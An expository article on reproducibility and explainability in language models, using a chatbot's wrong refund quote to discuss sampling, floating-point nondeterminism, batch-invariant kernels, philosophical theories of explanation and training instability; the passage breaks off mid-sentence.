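# Reproducing and explaining the behaviour of large neural networks

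## What it means to re-obtain a behaviour and to explain it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known examples today are language models, which produce text and power chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. Because the behaviour is mostly learned, repeating it and finding out why it happened are research problems, while in ordinary software they are routine engineering jobs. Researchers usually call the first problem reproducibility and the second interpretability or explainability.

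Suppose an online clothing shop runs a support chatbot on a language model. The shop refunds 80% of the price of opened goods, so a customer who returns an opened $120 coat should get $96. One evening in January, the chatbot tells such a customer to expect $120, and the customer keeps a screenshot. An engineer now has to reproduce the wrong answer, explain what caused it, fix the problem and identify who else it may have affected.

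Debugging ordinary software follows a settled order. In Andreas Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging*, the programmer first reproduces and simplifies the failure, then explains it through hypothesis, prediction and experiment. Zeller's example is a small program that should print "11 14" but prints "0 11". The first hypothesis is that the program works, which predicts "11 14", and running the program refutes it. The method relies on the program failing every time it gets the same input, which a chatbot may not do.

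### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learned in training. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference, and the weights stay fixed while it goes on. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could produce next, given all the text so far. A formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

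p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

*T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose each figure is a single token and, after the words "Your refund will be $", the model at temperature 1 gives a probability of 90% to "96", 8% to "120" and 2% to one other figure. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the probability of "120" drops to about 0.8%. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and the chatbot answers $96 every time.

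An engineer needs 36 attempts at temperature 1, or about 380 at temperature 0.5, to have a 95% chance of seeing the wrong figure at least once. Switching to greedy decoding to make the system repeatable makes the failure disappear in this case without fixing its cause.

A program computes the seemingly random draws from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. If the shop logged the seed, the engineer may be able to reproduce the bad answer. Most customers of a commercial model can't count on having the seed.

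Training also uses seeds, which fix the random starting weights and the order of the data. A pretraining run is one complete execution of the first stage of training, in which the program adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts the next token well across a large body of text. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. Developers save the weights along the way, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. If the supplier has changed the checkpoint behind the chatbot since January, the engineer is looking for the fault in a different set of weights.

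### Four senses of "reproducible"

Researchers define reproducibility and related terms inconsistently, and not only in machine learning. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects competing definitions of repeatability, replicability and reproducibility, including Drummond's: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." Some writers swap the two meanings, according to *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022), which treats the words as synonyms and instead divides reproducibility into exact, statistical, conceptual and measurement types. Sorting by type is also better for language models, though the types that matter are slightly different.

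An engineer who asks whether the refund error is reproducible could mean any of these:

- **The same bits.** The network computes exactly the same numbers from the same input, down to the last binary digit. This is bitwise reproduction.
- **The same text.** The same tokens come out.
- **The same rate.** Over many samples the behaviour turns up equally often, within sampling error.
- **The same behaviour after retraining.** A model trained again, from a different seed, behaves in the same way.

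A replay can reproduce the model's probabilities bit for bit and still produce different text. When the engineer replays the chat on the same checkpoint, the model again gives "120" exactly the probability it had in January, but sampling with a new seed produces "96".

Two checkpoints can produce the same text under greedy decoding but differ in how often they produce an error when sampled. Suppose the supplier ships a new checkpoint that gives "120" a probability of 20% and "96" a probability of 78%. Greedy decoding still yields the same text, word for word, with the figure $96, so a test suite built on it passes. But the shop serves customers at temperature 1, so they now get the wrong figure two and a half times as often.

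A behaviour can occur at the same rate each time one checkpoint is tested, yet at a different rate after retraining. If an engineer measures a rate of 8% on Monday and again on Friday, but someone then retrains the model from another seed and measures 1%, the 8% rate is a property of the first checkpoint and the training recipe does not guarantee it.

A rerun that doesn't match the original bit for bit can still match it in other ways. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on the other requests in the same batch, may change the last digits of the computed values without changing the most probable token. Two sets of a thousand answers can have the same error rate even if they share almost no sentences.

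Which sense the engineer needs depends on the question. To replay the disputed chat, the engineer needs the same text. To estimate how many customers got a wrong figure, they need a rate, and to decide whether to have the model retrained from scratch, they need evidence from more than one training run. What counts as the result also varies. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) adopts Goodman and colleagues' distinction between reproducing an outcome, its analysis and its interpretation. The interpretation can hold even if the outcome and analysis change. For example, a repeat study might still support the conclusion that the chatbot sometimes refunds too much for opened goods, even if no single answer recurs.

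### Explanation and rationalisation

After reproducing the error, the engineer could ask the chatbot why it quoted $120. Suppose it replies that the shop wanted to make a goodwill gesture to a loyal customer. This is a post hoc explanation, an account produced after the behaviour. It may also be a rationalisation, a plausible account that does not depend on what caused the behaviour. In that case, the chatbot would have given the same reply even if the cause had been different.

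The worry is older than language models. Its best-known source in psychology is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which used a review and a series of small experiments to challenge the practice of asking people for their reasons. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the experimenters asked about it directly.

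In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had influenced them. These reports did not match the actual effect. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

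Nisbett and Wilson argue that the reasons people give come from prior theories about what usually causes what. In a study that supports this, people read a passage from Updike's *Rabbit, Run* with or without a description of a messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Readers of the cut version predicted nearly the same pattern of effects when asked to guess, so those who had read the description knew no more about its effect than those who had not.

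The experiments do not show that self-reports are always wrong. Nisbett and Wilson expect them to be right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, though in their view only because people's prior theory then happens to fit. They also concede that they chose situations in which they thought people would err, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Whether language models explain their behaviour more accurately than shoppers do is a separate empirical question. An engineer can, however, rerun a model with one thing changed and no memory of the first run, which a psychologist cannot do with a shopper.

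### Prediction and intervention

A rationalisation does not explain a behaviour. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what counts as an explanation, and two of their answers apply directly to neural networks.

The older answer treats explanation as a kind of argument. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) say that an explanation consists of statements of particular conditions and general laws that together logically imply a description of the event. The laws must be necessary to the derivation, and the premises must be testable and true. For example, when a thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The explanation is that heat reaches the glass first and widens the tube, and that mercury, once warm, expands more than glass does.

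On this account, someone who knows the conditions and laws beforehand can predict an event with the same argument that explains it afterwards. An explanation that could not have served as a prediction is therefore not fully adequate. "The car turned over because a tyre burst" fails this test because many cars with burst tyres stay upright, and "The chatbot misread the policy" fails in the same way.

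Hempel later split the thesis into two claims in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He defended the first, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, and left open the second, that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation.

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the half of the thesis that Hempel defended. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, strikes only people with untreated syphilis, so the syphilis explains a patient's paresis. But only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it, so the right prediction for any one of them is that they will not. Hempel replied that a necessary condition by itself explains little, since otherwise buying a ticket would explain winning the sweepstakes. In his history of the debate, Wesley Salmon judged that Scriven's example counts against the thesis if it covers statistical explanations, but not against the narrower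 version about strict deduction. Salmon's own statistical model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, drops the demand for high probability. A factor C helps to explain B within a group A if P(B given A and C) differs from P(B given A).

The wrong refund is a case of this sort. Because the error occurs only 8% of the time, even an engineer who understands the fault should guess that the chatbot will answer the next customer with the same question correctly. The entry mentions a solution that suits language models well, which is to have the theory explain the probabilities rather than the individual outcomes. The cause of the fault explains the 8%, and the seed determines which customers get the bad token. A fair test of prediction should therefore require rates when the operator samples at random, and particular answers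 only under greedy decoding or a known seed.

Hempel was right to be wary of the other half of the thesis. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) distinguishes explanation from prediction by requiring an explanation to show how the outcome would change if someone changed the factors it cites. The change must be an intervention, meaning that it alters the factor X, affects the outcome Y only through X, and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Someone could intervene on a barometer by choosing readings with a random number generator and nailing the needle in place at each one. The readings would then no longer be correlated with storms.

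In the shop example, suppose that wrong refunds cluster in chats with angry customers. These customers are angry because their December sale parcels arrived late. For sale orders, the shop's software also adds an outdated policy page that promises full refunds to the text the model receives. When the engineer rewrites the angry messages politely and changes nothing else, the error rate stays at 8%. Removing the old page brings it close to zero. Like a falling barometer before a storm, anger accompanies the errors without causing them. The explanation based on goodwill towards loyal customers also fails if the error rate is the same for first-time customers.

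Relationships of this kind hold only within a certain range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of Hooke's law, F = −kX, which describes the pull of a spring unless it is stretched too far. Likewise, the engineer's finding may hold for coats on this checkpoint but fail for gift cards or on the next checkpoint.

The same entry reports an objection that is stronger for neural networks than for springs. If a better explanation is one that answers more what-if questions, then the most detailed description should always be the best explanation. For a language model, that description is the file of weights. Anyone who runs it can find out what the model would do with any changed input, but will learn almost nothing about why. A useful explanation must be short enough for a person to reason with, and should be tested by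 what that person can then do.

### Four tests for an explanation

Four tests follow from all this, and an explanation can pass some of them and fail others.

An explanation is reproducible if a second analyst reaches the same one. If two competent engineers examine the same checkpoint and name incompatible causes for a behaviour, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, the readers of *Rabbit, Run* agreed with people who had never seen the passage, and both groups were mistaken.

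*Does it name a cause known in advance?* The stocking and word-pair experiments are informative because the experimenters could establish the influence without relying on anyone's report. An engineer can similarly plant an outdated policy page in a test system and check whether an explanation method finds it. But a planted cause may be easier to find than a natural one.

*Does it predict new cases?* This is Hempel's requirement, except that the predictions are rates rather than certainties. The explanation should help a colleague forecast more accurately how often the chatbot will misquote refunds on orders nobody has tried yet. An explanation based on customers' anger would pass this test as long as the angry customers are the ones with sale orders.

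*Does acting on it work?* This is Woodward's requirement, and it is the one that the appeal to anger fails. The test can also mislead, because deleting the old page shortens the input. If the input's length caused the problem, the repair works for a reason the engineer has not understood. Replacing the page with harmless text of equal length would show whether the content or the length was the cause.

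A person has predictive control of a system if they can predict what it will do and can change it with known effects. Hempel and Oppenheim thought explanation mattered because it lets people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them. Predictive control comes in degrees, and a claim to have it needs to state the range of cases it covers. For the shop, it would mean correctly forecasting the error rate for a described class of orders, and how removing the page will affect that rate and the chatbot's other answers. An engineer who deletes the page and gets no more complaints has a fix, but does not yet know what else the deletion changed.

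## Running the same model again

Suppose the supplier still has January's checkpoint, and the engineer repeatedly sends it the customer's exact message at temperature zero. The chatbot's reply will often vary between runs, even though it isn't choosing words at random, because of the way computers add numbers.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their scale. Rounding each result to fit means the order of additions can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

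Real machines round in binary. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number and keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 and BF16 use half the memory and keep 10 and 7 digits respectively. BF16 is a common choice for running language models, and its values just above 1 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half a gap, so adding them first rounds the total up to the next value. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves it at 1, because each is less than half a gap and is rounded away. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

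A language model computes each token's score from long sums in layer after layer, so changing the order of addition slightly changes the probabilities. Usually the most likely token is far enough ahead for this not to matter. Yuan and colleagues show a case where it did. Two runs had produced the same text up to a certain point. In one run, the next token was "know" with a probability of 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word in each run. Every later token depends on all the text before it, so the two runs had different inputs from then on.

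In the shop's chat, rounding is very unlikely to swap the figures directly, since "96" has a probability of 90% and "120" has 8%. But it may change an earlier word. If the chatbot is almost equally likely to begin with "Since" or "As", the order of addition can determine which it picks, and the model then computes the probabilities of the two figures given that opening. If one opening makes "120" more likely than "96", greedy decoding gives the wrong refund on some runs and the right one on others.

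Logging the seed doesn't guarantee that a sampled answer will repeat either. A simple sampling method draws a number between 0 and 1, then chooses "96" if the number is below 0.90 and "120" if it is between 0.90 and 0.98. Suppose January's draw was 0.9004, which gave "120". If rounding during the replay raises the probability of "96" to 0.901, the same draw gives "96".

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts directly on four models, using processors from NVIDIA and Huawei. They ran the same questions alongside varying sets of other questions and compared the token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, and the pattern was much the same for every model and processor. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' answers are less repeatable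 mainly because those models more often give competing tokens similar probabilities or write longer answers. If so, the engineer could estimate from a single run how easily an answer would change, by looking for places where the leading tokens had similar probabilities.

### Why a busy server gives different answers

None of this explains why the order of addition changes between two runs of the same program. The usual explanation involves the GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that runs most language models. A GPU has many cores working at once, and if it adds their results in the order they finish, the total will vary unpredictably.

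In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, challenged that explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It pointed out that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and get identical bits each time. Some operations add results in the order they arrive, but the forward pass, which computes the scores for the next token from the input text, typically contains none of them. If the server receives exactly the same batch of requests again, it computes the same numbers.

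Later measurements agree. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs when the GPU model, software, number format and number of GPUs were fixed. Certain routines for unpacking compressed weights were an exception.

The batch does change between runs. A server processes requests in batches to save time, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. The customer's message might share a batch with sixty others on a January evening, while the engineer's replay might share one with two others the next morning. The software divides the work among the GPU's cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes how the additions are grouped. The server is deterministic, because the same batch always gives the same output. But the customer cannot see the rest of the batch, and so sees the same message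 get different answers for no apparent reason. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the effect is not limited to GPUs.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on a realistic workload. Two open models were given 1,319 school-level maths problems with greedy decoding, at loads of eight problems at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed with the load on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B the counts were 484 and 16. Yet Qwen3-30B-A3B's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A developer can therefore ignore the load when measuring how good that model is at such problems, but not when explaining why it got a particular one wrong.

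### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is a small GPU program that carries out one operation. Thinking Machines Lab set out to make every kernel in the forward pass batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. Only three operations needed changes, because the others don't add up long lists of numbers.

**Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires summing their squares. If one core handles the whole list, the order of addition is the same for any batch size. But with a small batch this leaves some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and combines their partial sums, which changes how the additions are grouped. The simplest fix is to keep each list on one core and accept the idle cores, since small batches run quickly anyway.

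In *matrix multiplication*, the model combines its inputs with its weights, and each number in the result is a long sum of products. The kernel divides the grid of results into tiles and assigns each tile to one core. A small batch produces too few tiles to occupy every core. Standard software then splits the sums between cores, or switches to a GPU instruction for smaller tiles, which may add the products in a different order. The lab's version uses the same configuration for every batch size and is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library.

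Attention is the hardest of the three. At each token, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, so the sum runs along the text. To save work, the software keeps a cache of results for tokens it has already processed. If 80 tokens are in the cache, 48 are new, and the kernel works in blocks of 32, processing the two groups separately takes three blocks for the first and two for the second. Processing all 128 tokens together would take four blocks, with the numbers grouped differently. The lab's fix is to write the new entries into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the layout is always the same.

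One core would take too long to compute the whole sum for a long text, so the sum is split among several cores. The usual method is to choose the number of pieces that keeps all the cores busy, for example four pieces of 250 tokens for a text of 1,000. The lab instead fixes the size of a piece, so the same text always splits into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, however busy the server is.

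To test the repair, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The standard kernels produced 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout, which shows that the batch caused the variation. A test with one prompt can't show how often answers vary in general.

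In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the deterministic kernels. The lab reduced this to 42 seconds by improving the attention kernel.

### More digits instead of a fixed order

Another approach makes the rounding errors smaller without changing the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested it on four small models, two of which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They tested each set-up in BF16, FP16 and FP32 on mathematics and programming problems.

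The most striking result was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models, on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 points in FP16 and zero in FP32.

AIME'24 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.33 points, and 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16, 1.12 in FP16 and 0.12 in FP32. Much of the 9.15-point figure therefore comes from the small size of the test. Still, if a new method is claimed to gain three points on AIME'24 from a single greedy run, a different number of GPUs could produce the same gain.

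The texts varied far more than the scores. In BF16, almost all of this model's MATH500 answers differed between set-ups, and the first difference came on average around the 65th token. In FP32, few answers diverged (2.2% in the paper's main text, 5.8% in an appendix table), and they did so much later, around token 1,800. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of a typical answer from this model also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the set-ups, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length. A long chain of reasoning has more points where the top two tokens are almost equally likely, and more text after each one that can change.

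Using FP32 does not guarantee identical answers. On the hardest programming problems, about 24% of the reasoning model's answers still diverged. The extra precision makes rounding less likely to change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, but the order of addition still changes with the batch and the hardware.

FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. The conversion can't restore the digits lost by storing the weights in BF16, but that loss is the same on every run. The rounding of the sums varies between runs, and LayerCast reduces that variation by doing the sums in FP32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, though it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. In a test on MATH500, fewer than 3.4%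 of answers diverged.

Evaluators who sample can also reduce the variation by averaging over more answers. At temperature 0.7, with 16 answers per question, the reasoning model's average score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across set-ups in BF16. With 64 answers per question, this fell to 0.4 points. FP32 then had a higher standard deviation, 0.7 points, but chance is enough to explain this: with 30 × 64 = 1,920 answers, independent random draws alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend many samples with error bars for anyone who has the resources, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

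### Later repairs and what they cost

Batch-invariant kernels remove only the variation caused by batching. Large models are often split across several GPUs, each holding a slice of every weight matrix, so the GPUs must add their partial results together. Changing the number of GPUs changes how these sums are grouped. Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 problems in 12 set-ups, with one, two, four or eight GPUs and three batch sizes (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, 2026, first released in November 2025). The standard software produced 12 different texts per problem, and batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this only to an average of 7.87.

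Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding numbers in a fixed tree. Eight numbers always combine as ((a+b)+(c+d)) + ((e+f)+(g+h)). One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can compute half each, and four can compute a pair each, but the additions are the same in every case. With kernels that add in this order, all 12 set-ups gave identical text. The complete package took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 inference. They attribute part of this to kernels they had not yet optimised.

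By mid-2026 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had built this property into a large model from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that are batch-invariant in inference and deterministic in training, and that produce identical bits across pretraining, post-training and inference. Attention uses two kernels. One keeps each text on a single group of cores, while the other spreads a text over several groups to finish the last, partly filled round of work sooner. Both add in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing a bit. Training needed separate fixes because some of its operations add results in the order they arrive. DeepSeek gives each group of cores its own store for partial sums, then adds the stores in a fixed order. It calls the overhead in attention "negligible" but gives no timings for it.

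A supplier may also want two different kernels to produce the same bits, for instance when it replaces one with a faster one. This is difficult when one of them belongs to a closed library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, whose order of addition is not public. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found the order by exploiting rounding. On the three-digit machine, (1000 + 1) − 1000 gives 0, but 1 + (1000 − 1000) gives 1. Similarly, they put a tiny number at the start of a row of zeros and moved a huge number and its negative along the row. As long as all three belonged to the same partial sum, the tiny number was lost to rounding and the total was zero. In a row of 576 numbers, the tiny number reappeared in the total when the pair reached position 192, which showed that the library was splitting the sum into parts of 192.

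Yang and colleagues used many such probes to build open kernels that reproduce the library's results. On 110,813 randomly chosen matrix shapes, their kernels matched the library bit for bit except in 60 cases, where a bug in the library leaves out the end of a very long sum. On larger multiplications, their kernels ran at 56% to 93% of the library's speed. When they merged a multiplication with the operation that follows it, the merged version ran at 95% to 168% of the speed of the library's two separate steps. They also wrote a program that reads two compiled kernels and decides, without running either, whether they will always give the same bits. In tests on more than 51,000 compiled versions, running the kernels on hardware confirmed the matches the program had certified. The program is conservative and sometimes classifies kernels as different when they always agree.

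Detent, from November 2026, is the general fix that slows serving the least so far. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving software chooses among them based on the batch. The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, avoid this choice by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent instead finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice and fixes them in advance, tuned for the traffic the operator expects. On two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal software, while the built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The largest gaps come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two comparisons where every system ran within its capacity, the built-in modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

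Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42, an earlier system that doesn't change the kernels. LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them with a fixed order of addition and discards any that don't match. An operator can therefore limit the recomputation to requests that need to be repeatable. In tests by Xin and colleagues, which used their own adaptation of LLM-42, its delay was 1.15 to 1.20 times Detent's when only 2% of requests were deterministic, and four to five times Detent's when all of them were.

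Detent adds little running time only when traffic is stable. With values tuned for the wrong kind of work, one model took more than four times as long. Its guarantee also holds only for one model on one hardware set-up with one choice of values, and keeping answers the same when the number of GPUs changes would also require kernels like Zhang and colleagues'. Even so, within about 14 months the extra time needed to repeat an answer exactly fell from about 60% in the first demonstration to between 4% and 17% under good conditions. The tests used different models and hardware, so the comparison is rough.

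Customers of a commercial service can't install any of this themselves, so they depend on the controls the supplier offers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI let customers set a seed and returned a "system fingerprint" to help them notice changes on its side, but promised only "mostly consistent" output. Temperature and seed control the random draw but not the batch, the number of GPUs or the kernels, so a customer who sets both can still get a different answer when the service is busy.

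### Is exact repetition worth having?

Joshi and colleagues think deterministic inference is the wrong goal, in a paper whose subtitle begins "Why Deterministic Inference Kills". They argue that a language model defines a distribution of possible answers to a prompt, and that forcing it to give one answer hides that distribution. They report that tests with a single deterministic answer underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail. Models that seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording of a prompt often failed on paraphrases, and rare but dangerous answers appeared only when they drew many samples. Methods that sample several solutions and take a vote lost accuracy because every sample was the same.

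Most of these complaints are about greedy decoding, which batch invariance doesn't require. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 from each of three models and replayed every one bit for bit in different batches. Zhang and colleagues also tested their kernels on sampled text with fixed seeds. With such a system, the shop could estimate the distribution of answers by drawing 1,000 with different seeds, find the wrong refund in about 80 of them, and replay any of those 80.

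Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction between randomness that the operator chooses and randomness that the hardware introduces. They also accept that identical bits are "extremely valuable" for debugging, regression testing and some audits. The remaining dispute is about priorities. They would put two other goals first: keeping the distribution of answers the same across seeds, hardware and batches, and keeping the meaning or outcome the same when the wording changes.

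Variation caused by server load is also a poor way to learn about a model's distribution. In the Feynman test, 99.2% of the answers said "Queens", but this doesn't mean that the model gave "Queens" a probability of 99.2%. Under greedy decoding, a token that is always slightly less probable than the top one never appears. The split reflects how often server load changed which of the nearly tied tokens ranked first, and that depends on who else was using the server.

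The objection is right about correctness and rewording. Suppose the chatbot quotes $96 whenever a customer writes that the coat is "opened", and $120 whenever a customer writes "unwrapped". With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, it will keep giving those two quotes, and each will pass any test of repeatability. Running the first message a thousand times would only produce the same answer, so the engineer has to vary the message to find the fault.

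### Debugging, training and audit

Exact repetition is most useful for finding out what a single change did. If the engineer removes the outdated policy page and the answer goes from $120 to $96, the server's load may have caused the difference. With a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels, the edit must have caused it, though not necessarily because of what the page said. Any edit slightly alters all the later probabilities, and like rounding, this can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The engineer still needs the comparison with harmless text of equal length, and enough different orders to estimate a rate.

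Repeatability also makes software faults easier to see, because any mismatch between runs that should agree to the last bit is a sign that something is wrong. Without it, engineers get used to small differences and loosen the tolerances in their tests, so they can miss a real bug. Thinking Machines Lab warns against this habit, and serving faults of this kind have reached customers of commercial models. DeepSeek similarly says that deterministic training makes it easier for its researchers to find the numerical cause when the training error suddenly jumps.

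Bit-for-bit reproducibility can also make reinforcement learning more stable. In this kind of post-training, the model generates answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour those that scored well. One program usually generates the answers, and another recomputes their token probabilities and adjusts the weights. If the two programs round differently, the adjustment is calculated for a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers. Xin and colleagues reran a training recipe known to have trouble with this mismatch. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When the two programs' results matched bit for bit, it rose to 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and avoided it in the same way, but found that a statistical correction for the mismatch also worked.

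An auditor can use exact repetition to check a record. If the supplier has logged the request, the seed, the checkpoint and the set-up, an auditor with the same equipment can run the request again and compare the outputs bit for bit. A match is strong evidence that this checkpoint produced this text, and that nobody swapped in a cheaper model or edited the log. For the disputed refund, it would settle whether the customer's screenshot is genuine. However, the auditor needs access to the weights, which suppliers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. A match also doesn't explain what caused the error.

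### Agents and their surroundings

An agent is a language model that uses tools to search, run programs, or read and change records, and the result of each action becomes part of its next input. A single changed token in a search query can bring back different documents, and every later step depends on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when several models work together, variation in one model's output can spread through the whole system and make faults hard to trace.

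Rerunning a model exactly requires the same inputs as well as the same arithmetic. Suppose the shop's chatbot looks up the order, reads the policy and pays the refund itself. To rerun the January chat, the engineer needs the order database, the policy pages and the date as they were that evening. If the database now lists the coat as returned, the model receives different text and will compute a different answer, even with bit-exact kernels.

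The engineer can log every tool's replies and feed them back during the rerun. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests. Once the engineer changes something to test a repair, the agent may request a record it never opened in January, and the log won't contain the reply. A copy of the whole database from that day would supply that record, but the shop can't copy the courier's tracking service or another company's model.

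Some actions are also unsafe to repeat, since a rerun on the live system could pay the customer twice. The engineer has to use a test system, which may not share the feature of the live one that caused the error. For agents, it is therefore often more practical to reproduce the error rate than the exact text. The engineer can run the task many times, restoring the test system to the same saved state before each run, and count how often the agent pays too much.

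## Training the same model again

If the supplier no longer has January's checkpoint but still has the data and code that produced it, it could retrain the model and check whether the new one makes the same refund error. The two models would probably score similarly on standard tests, but they might well give the same customer different figures because training magnifies small differences far more reliably than inference does.

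### How one changed bit becomes a different model

At each training step, the program measures the model's error (the loss) on a batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Random seeds fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and any random changes to them, such as flipping a picture left to right. Even with the same seeds, the processor can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

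Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 networks for each source of variation, holding the other sources fixed, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The networks scored about 90%, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. On average, two networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test pictures when only the starting weights varied, 10.5% when only the arithmetic varied, and 10.7% when everything varied.

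The effects aren't additive because almost any disturbance is enough to produce the full difference. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and trained again with everything else identical. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three, though both networks finished at about 90%. Over many such pairs, the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as a new seed. A small language model showed the same pattern.

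Each update depends on the weights left by the previous one, so a difference carries over into every later step, but it doesn't have to grow. In a model with only one layer, Summers and Dinneen found that the altered run stayed close to the original throughout. The loss of such a model has a single lowest level, and every run heads towards it. In a network with several layers, many different weight settings fit the training data about equally well, and a tiny difference can decide which one a run reaches.

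### The butterfly effect

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when in training this happens. They removed all the noise from training, so that two copies of a network would stay identical unless one was altered. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered one copy once, and trained both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order. The alteration was either random noise added to the weights or the equivalent of one extra training step on a random batch, scaled to a chosen size.

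They compared the finished networks in four ways. The simplest was the distance between the two sets of weights. Another was the loss barrier, which shows whether two networks A and B lie in the same valley of the loss. It mixes their weights in every proportion α between 0 and 1 and finds the largest rise in loss along the way:

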